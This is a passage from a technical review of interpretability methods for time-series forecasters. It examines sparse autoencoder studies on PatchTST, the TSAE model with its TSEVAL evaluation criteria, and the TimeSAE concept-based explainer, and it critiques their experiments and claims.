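The controls that Mavani and colleagues used for probes would also work for SAEs. Researchers could train the same kind of SAE on the raw patches, on an untrained copy of the network and on the pretrained model, then compare how well each SAE's features match known patterns in new series. Features that appear only in the pretrained model would be the most likely to reflect something it learned, and the most worth removing or steering.

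## Sparse autoencoders on PatchTST and criteria for judging features

PatchTST is a small transformer that researchers train to forecast one dataset at a time. Unlike a TSFM, it does not have to store patterns from many fields in one set of weights, so findings about its features may not carry over to TSFMs. But its small size makes some questions easier to test. Yıldırım used it to ask whether a forecaster needs superposition, the usual reason for giving an SAE a large dictionary. Liu and Xie used it to compare five kinds of SAE. They also proposed six criteria for judging features, which researchers could apply to TSFMs too.

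### How dictionary size can test for superposition

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define features as being in superposition when their directions overlap but a single decoder can still recover each feature's value to a chosen accuracy. Suppose a layer with one dimension stores two rare events, a spike of strength s and a drop of strength d, as h = s − d. If the two almost never coincide, max(0, h) recovers s and max(0, −h) recovers d, but a linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

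An SAE would need two dictionary directions, +1 and −1, to recover both the spikes and the drops. Yıldırım's test applies the same reasoning to a whole layer. If the layer stores many more features than it has dimensions, a dictionary smaller than the layer must leave out most of them, and a much larger dictionary should preserve the forecast much better.

A benefit from the larger dictionary would not prove superposition, because an SAE can also split one of the network's features into several of its own, as Shi and colleagues point out. Finding no benefit is more informative, if the layer matters to the forecast.

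### One layer against three

Yıldırım first trained a PatchTST with a single transformer layer and hidden states of only 16 to 128 dimensions. The published PatchTST has three layers, and its developers tuned it separately for each dataset. The table compares some of the MSEs of Yıldırım's PatchTST and the published one.

| Dataset | Forecast steps | Three layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 96 | 0.152 | 0.148 |
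| Electricity | 720 | 0.202 | 0.205 |
| ETTm1 | 336 | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| Traffic | 192 | 0.385 | 0.417 |
| ETTh2 | 336 | 0.331 | 0.384 |

The smaller model does about as well on weather and electricity, but its error is 16% higher in the last row. Over all 28 comparisons, its error is 3.5% higher on average, more than the gap of about 2% that Yıldırım mentions. The comparison shows that one narrow layer is enough for reasonable forecasts on these datasets, but it does not isolate the effect of depth, because the models also differ in tuning, normalisation and position encoding.

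### What the larger dictionaries added

Yıldırım trained the SAEs on the activations inside the layer's MLP, just after its nonlinearity. Depending on the dataset, there are 32 to 256 of these activations per patch. The dictionaries had half, one and four times as many features as there were activations per patch (16, 32 and 128 features for ETTh1). Yıldırım then ran the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations.

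The table shows how much this raised the forecast's MSE, next to the effect of setting all the MLP's activations to zero.

| Dataset, forecast steps | MLP zeroed | Half-size dictionary | Fourfold dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 96 | +131.4% | +3.28% | +2.89% |
| Weather, 96 | +55.2% | +0.42% | +0.23% |
| Traffic, 336 | +12.3% | +2.99% | +1.23% |
| ETTh1, 96 | +7.0% | +0.01% | 0.00% |
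| ETTh2, 336 | −0.9% | −0.94% | −0.93% |

Across all datasets and horizons, replacing the smallest dictionary with the largest produced an average absolute change of only 0.214 percentage points. The electricity result is the best evidence for Yıldırım's conclusion, because the forecast clearly needs the MLP there, yet 128 features preserve nearly all the benefit of a layer with 256 dimensions. If the forecast depended on more than 256 features, the half-size dictionary should have worsened it much more.

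The test is not very informative on the ETT datasets. Zeroing the whole MLP changes the error by between −0.9% and +8.3%, so even a poor reconstruction could increase it only slightly. In the last row of the table, inserting either SAE has almost exactly the same effect as removing the MLP.

The large effect of zeroing on electricity may also overstate how much information the MLP provides. For 720-step forecasts, the half-size dictionary used an average of 0.6 features per patch, so many patches had no active features and received the same SAE output. Even so, the error rose by only 2.0%, compared with 25.4% when the MLP was zeroed. Later computation may depend mostly on a constant output from the MLP, so few features of any kind would be required. Replacing the activations with their average would test this.

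Yıldırım also expected that, under superposition, a large dictionary would use many of its additional features. Outside the traffic data, at least 93% of the features in the fourfold dictionaries were active at some point. On traffic, 55–66% were inactive at three of the four horizons. Yıldırım argues that activity alone does not indicate superposition, because the active features outside traffic made no difference to the forecast. If so, inactive features are not good evidence against superposition either, although the paper's abstract cites them as such.

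The larger dictionaries did capture more of the activations. For 96-step forecasts on ETTh2, the average number of active features per patch rose from 4.6 to 10.4, and the reconstruction error fell by almost half. The MLP therefore contains structure that the small dictionary misses, but this structure contributes little to these forecasts.

### Amplifying the strongest features

Yıldırım also took the ten features with the highest total activation in each fourfold dictionary and multiplied their strengths by five. The forecasts changed by an average of 0.031 standard deviations of the data, and by at most 0.061. Yıldırım takes this to suggest that no single feature strongly controls the forecast.

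It is hard to tell whether 0.031 is small for this kind of intervention, because the average covers the whole test set and multiplying an inactive feature changes nothing. A feature that is active in only 5% of windows, and moves the forecast by 0.6 in those windows, would also average 0.03. Moving the activations the same distance in a random direction would provide a comparison.

A weak response to one feature is also poor evidence about superposition, which concerns how many features share the network's dimensions. The response could be weak because the network stores many overlapping features that each contribute a little, or because it stores a few perpendicular features that barely affect later layers.

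### Easy benchmarks, or time series as such?

Yıldırım attributes the results to the benchmarks. DLinear, a forecaster with a single linear layer, rivals many transformers on these datasets, and another simple model, FITS, matches PatchTST with 10,000 to 50,000 parameters. If a weighted sum of past values forecasts a series well, the network has little need to store hundreds of specialised features.

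This explanation has some support, because the larger dictionary helped most on traffic and electricity, where the model also needed wider layers, and made almost no difference on ETTh1 and ETTh2. But the improvements are too small and inconsistent to show that more demanding series would produce superposition.

A more direct test would use synthetic series made from, say, 100 rare shapes, each with its own continuation. A model with a hidden state of 16 numbers could forecast them well only by sharing dimensions among the shapes. If the larger dictionaries recovered the shapes and improved the forecast, the lack of improvement on ETT would be due to the data; otherwise, comparing dictionary sizes would be too weak a test of superposition. Yıldırım's study includes no case where superposition is known to exist.

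The placement of the SAEs also matters because the MLP's activations have twice as many dimensions as the residual stream, so the network has the least need to overlap features there. Yıldırım acknowledges this and argues that finding no superposition even there is informative. This reasoning seems backwards, because a model could keep its features separate in the MLP's 32 dimensions and still overlap them in the residual stream's 16, which Yıldırım did not examine. The results therefore support the claim that the tested part of PatchTST does not need a large dictionary on several common benchmarks, which is narrower than the study's title, *Superposition Is Not Necessary*.

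Yıldırım contrasts this with the features that *Dissecting Chronos* and *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* recovered from TSFMs. Those studies do not establish superposition either, because an SAE can find interpretable features whether or not their directions overlap.

### Shared and private dictionaries

Liu and Xie start from a different problem. An ordinary SAE uses one dictionary for every token, and in data with several variables, the same feature may come to represent different patterns in different variables. Their SAE, called TSAE, has a shared dictionary for all variables and a smaller private dictionary for each one. It reconstructs the hidden state for variable c as

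ĥ = D_shared z_shared + D_c z_private + b

where the z's are the feature strengths. In electricity transformer data, for example, a shared feature could represent a steep rise in any variable, while a private one could represent a pattern that occurs only in the oil temperature. Training encourages this division but does not guarantee it. A private feature can also duplicate a shared one, although a penalty discourages this.

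TSAE also separates whether a feature is present from how strong it is. A common way to train an SAE is to penalise the sum of the strengths, which makes them too small. If a feature's true strength is 5 and the SAE minimises (5 − a)² + 2a, it will choose a = 4. TSAE instead computes

z = m(h) if g(h) > 0, and 0 otherwise

It applies the penalty to the gate g, so the magnitude m can stay at 5. Other researchers developed this gating for language models, and one of the four comparison SAEs also uses it.

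The third addition discourages features from switching on and off between similar neighbouring patches. For each pair of neighbours, the penalty is

w · ‖z_next − z‖₁, with w = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

The distance is the root mean squared difference between the two patches after normalisation, and σ is 1 in the main experiments. Two patches that differ by 0.5 have a weight of 0.88, so changes in features between them are heavily penalised. At a distance of 3, the weight is 0.01, so features can change with little penalty when the series has a spike or a sudden shift.

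### Comparison with four other SAEs

Liu and Xie trained TSAE and four other SAEs on the same PatchTST hidden states. Of these four, one penalises the sum of feature strengths (L1), one uses gating, one keeps only the strongest features (TopK), and one learns a threshold for each feature (JumpReLU). They set the sparsity of each SAE so that about 256 of 2,048 features were active per token.

To measure the effect on the forecast, they used the normalised forecast-reconstruction error (NFRE), which compares the forecast from the reconstructed state with the forecast from the original one. Their fine-tuning stage defines this kind of error as

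MSE(f(ĥ), f(h)) / Var(f(h))

where f is the rest of the forecaster. An NFRE of 0.005 means that inserting the SAE changes the forecasts by a mean squared amount equal to 0.5% of their variance.

Each cell of the table gives TSAE's result followed by the best result among the other four. Liu and Xie averaged the results over three training runs and multiplied the first two measures by 1,000.

| Measure | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | Weather |
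|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 13.44 / 13.59 | 6.04 / 7.99 | 10.35 / 11.44 | 1.70 / 1.85 |
| NFRE (lower) | 5.10 / 5.33 | 2.70 / 3.66 | 5.00 / 5.50 | 2.52 / 2.84 |
| Transition rate (lower) | 0.073 / 0.143 | 0.050 / 0.055 | 0.047 / 0.083 | 0.019 / 0.031 |
| Selectivity (higher) | 0.639 / 0.612 | 0.327 / 0.335 | 0.615 / 0.638 | 0.574 / 0.577 |
| Correlation with shape (higher) | 0.541 / 0.653 | 0.571 / 0.752 | 0.571 / 0.598 | 0.310 / 0.321 |
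| Calibration error (lower) | 0.624 / 0.567 | 0.595 / 0.520 | 0.673 / 0.608 | 0.768 / 0.725 |
| Inactive features (lower) | 8.0% / 0% | 4.3% / 2.5% | 3.1% / 0% | 19.5% / 0% |

TSAE has the lowest NFRE on all four datasets, by 4.3–26.4% on the ETT sets and 11.3% on weather, but its lead on ETTh1 is smaller than the variation between training runs. Only TSAE had the advantage of extra fine-tuning on forecast error, which NFRE measures, and none of the component tests leaves this stage out. Its other advantage is having more features. With seven variables, it has 3,584 (1,792 shared and 256 private per variable), while each of the others has 2,048.

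TSAE's features are not generally easier to interpret. TSAE has a higher calibration error than the L1 SAE on every dataset, even though its gating was supposed to prevent the L1 penalty from lowering feature strengths. The calibration measure may be unable to detect this benefit. If the penalty lowers every active strength by the same amount, it does not change how well a straight line fits the strengths plotted against the patch's slope.

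The low transition rate seems to come mainly from the private dictionaries. Removing them raised the rate by 39–69%, while removing the continuity penalty raised it by only about 6%. Because dictionary size affects this rate, Liu and Xie also compared only the 24 strongest features of each token. On ETTh2, neighbouring patches shared about 19 of these 24 features under TSAE and 15 under the L1 SAE.

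TSAE's advantage in reconstruction carried over to iTransformer, which has one token per variable, but not to DLinear. On DLinear, the gated SAE had an NFRE of 6.88 and JumpReLU had 7.02, compared with 7.91 for TSAE. TSAE also ranked third on reconstruction error, not second as stated in the text. The comparison was uneven because the gated SAE used 314 active features per token and TSAE only 215. But the gated SAE had a similar surplus of active features on iTransformer and still did worse than TSAE there, so the surplus may not fully explain its lower NFRE on DLinear.

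### The six criteria of TSEVAL

A dictionary can reconstruct hidden states accurately even if its features are meaningless to a person or irrelevant to the forecast. Liu and Xie therefore propose TSEVAL, a protocol with six criteria that each support a different claim about a feature.

Fidelity is the average squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original and reconstructed states. It measures how much of the hidden state the SAE loses. It applies to the dictionary as a whole, and individual features can be hard to interpret even when reconstruction is perfect. For instance, a dictionary made up of the positive and negative directions of the hidden state's axes would reconstruct every state exactly, but one of its features might respond both to a rise in load and to noise in temperature. That feature would fail the next criterion, coherence.

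Coherence measures whether a feature's activations are concentrated in particular variables or temporal contexts. A simple version is the share of its strongest activations that come from one variable. If 18 of the top 20 come from oil temperature, the share is 0.9. This measure can expose a feature that mixes unrelated patterns. But a feature that activates for every oil temperature patch, whatever its shape, would get a perfect score. It would fail calibration, because its strength would not follow any property of the patch. TSAE's private features score well on this measure because the software never uses them for any other variable.

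To measure calibration, TSEVAL compares a feature's strength with eight measures of the raw patch, including its slope, volatility and curvature, and keeps the one that fits best. The error is the residual of a standardised linear fit. With least squares, the mean squared residual is 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.74 gives an error of about 0.45. This detects a "steep slope" feature whose strength does not increase with steepness. Choosing the best of eight measures will make even an unrelated feature look somewhat calibrated, so the fit needs checking on new patches. A feature could also track the slope perfectly but fail the forecast sensitivity test because later layers do not use its direction.

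Forecast sensitivity is the average increase in forecast error when one feature is removed:

FIS_i = average of [ℓ(f(ĥ without feature i), y) − ℓ(f(ĥ), y)]

Here ℓ is the loss and y is the true outcome. The SAE is in place in both terms, so the error from inserting it cancels, unlike in the Chronos-T5 ablations. If the error is 0.40 with every feature present and 0.42 with one removed, the score is 0.02. A score near zero can mean that a feature describes the input but has no effect on forecast accuracy. However, a feature that improves half the forecasts and worsens the other half equally would also score zero.

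Reconstruction errors may cause a high sensitivity score. Suppose the forecast depends on the larger of two components, u and v, both equal to 3 in the original state, and the SAE preserves u but loses v. Removing u from the reconstruction then lowers the maximum from 3 to 0, while removing it from the original state changes nothing, because v is still 3. To detect this, the hidden-state control subtracts the feature's contribution from the original state, giving h − z_i d_i, and compares the effect with that of removing the feature from the reconstruction.

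This control does not show whether any disturbance to the hidden state would have the same effect, although Liu and Xie describe it as a test of that. Because the decoder is linear, both interventions subtract the same vector and differ only in their starting points. Testing for a general effect would require subtracting a random vector of the same length. A feature can also pass the control and be uninformative. For example, a feature that only indicates a high level in the last patch may affect the forecast equally from both starting points but add nothing to what an analysis of the input would show.

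The input-level comparison addresses that problem by comparing the features with saliency maps and with occlusion, which hides part of the input and measures how the forecast changes. If a feature only marks the patches that these methods already identify as important, reading the hidden states has added little. A feature for a daily cycle spread evenly over the history could pass, because no single patch stands out. It might still fail calibration, but the cause would be the choice of measures, not the feature, because slope and volatility within a patch do not capture a cycle that spans several patches.

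Liu and Xie report results for the first three criteria and ablate a few selected features, but they give none for the hidden-state control or the input-level comparison. They also say that the forecast sensitivity score does not estimate a causal effect. Their software connects to 18 forecasting models, but for most of these they tested only that it runs.

Good scores can be misleading without a comparison. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs whose directions were kept close to their random starting values. These SAEs still scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Training such an SAE on PatchTST would show which TSEVAL scores depend on learned directions.

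### Removing a feature and a matched control

To test whether individual features affect the forecast, Liu and Xie selected some that correlate with a property of the patch. In ETTh1, two shared features correlate with the absolute slope (0.74 and 0.72), and two private features correlate with the volatility of their variable (both 0.60). They matched each tested feature with a control feature that had a lower correlation and a similar activation rate, within a factor of 1.4. They then removed each feature from the reconstruction and compared the average change in the forecast.

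| Type of feature | Change relative to control |
|---|---|
| Shared, three ETT datasets | 2.04, 2.05 and 2.40 times |
| Private, ETTh1 | 2.97 times |
| Private, ETTh2 | 1.06 times |
| Private, ETTm1 | 1.30 times |

The selected shared features changed the forecast at least twice as much as their controls on every dataset. The private features had a clear advantage only on ETTh1.

Matching features by how often they activate does not account for how strongly they activate, and removing a stronger feature moves the hidden state further. If the selected feature typically has a strength of 4 and its control 2, and their dictionary directions are equally long, a ratio of 2 would be unsurprising whatever the features represent. Liu and Xie could account for this by also matching the length of the removed vector.

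They also measured only how much the forecast changed. A slope feature should mainly affect the forecast's slope and leave a daily cycle intact, so measuring the two separately would test its label more directly. The comparison used selected features from one training run per dataset, so the ratios do not describe the whole dictionary.

### Explaining a forecaster from its inputs and outputs

Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues presented a method at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that shares the name *TimeSAE* with the SAE for MOMENT but doesn't use a model's hidden states. It learns a dictionary of patterns, called concepts, from the raw series and queries the forecaster as a black box. Its results can therefore suggest which input patterns affect a prediction, but not how the network represents them.

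The encoder turns a series x into concept strengths c, and the decoder turns these into a reconstructed series g(c). Training rewards reconstructions that give the same prediction as the original series. To score an explanation, Oublal and colleagues remove the concepts it identifies as relevant, which leaves c⁻, and calculate the faithfulness

F = ‖f(x) − f(g(c⁻))‖²

A higher score means a larger change in the prediction, including any change caused by imperfect reconstruction. Suppose the prediction is 10 for the original series, 9 for the full reconstruction and 8 after removal. The score is 4, although the removal itself changed the prediction by only 1. Comparing with f(g(c)) instead, as TSEVAL does for hidden states, would avoid this.

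Reconstruction error probably doesn't explain most of the faithfulness score. When Oublal and colleagues trained the method without rewarding it for matching predictions, which should make its reconstructions match them less closely, the score fell from 2.12 to 1.31.

*TimeSAE* tests its explainer outside the training distribution by training it on ETTh1 and evaluating it on ETTh2, which has different seasonal patterns. Faithfulness fell only from 2.12 to 2.09, while that of TimeX++, an earlier explanation method, fell from 1.78 to 1.73. A second measure scores how well the explanation picks out the parts of the input labelled as important. On this measure, *TimeSAE* fell from 0.741 to 0.641 and TimeX++ from 0.719 to 0.628. *TimeSAE* still scored higher on the new data, but its decline was slightly larger, which does not fit the paper's claim that its performance degrades substantially less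 than that of earlier methods.

Oublal and colleagues credit its robustness to a consistency loss. During training, they combine concepts from different series, decode the combination into a new series and require the encoder to recover the same concepts. Removing this loss lowered faithfulness from 2.12 to 1.61, but they measured this on FreqShapes, a synthetic dataset, and not in the transfer from ETTh1 to ETTh2. The full method's scores on FreqShapes are identical to those reported for ETTh1, so one of the two tables may contain an error. Repeating the ablation on ETTh2 would show whether the loss helps with unfamiliar data.
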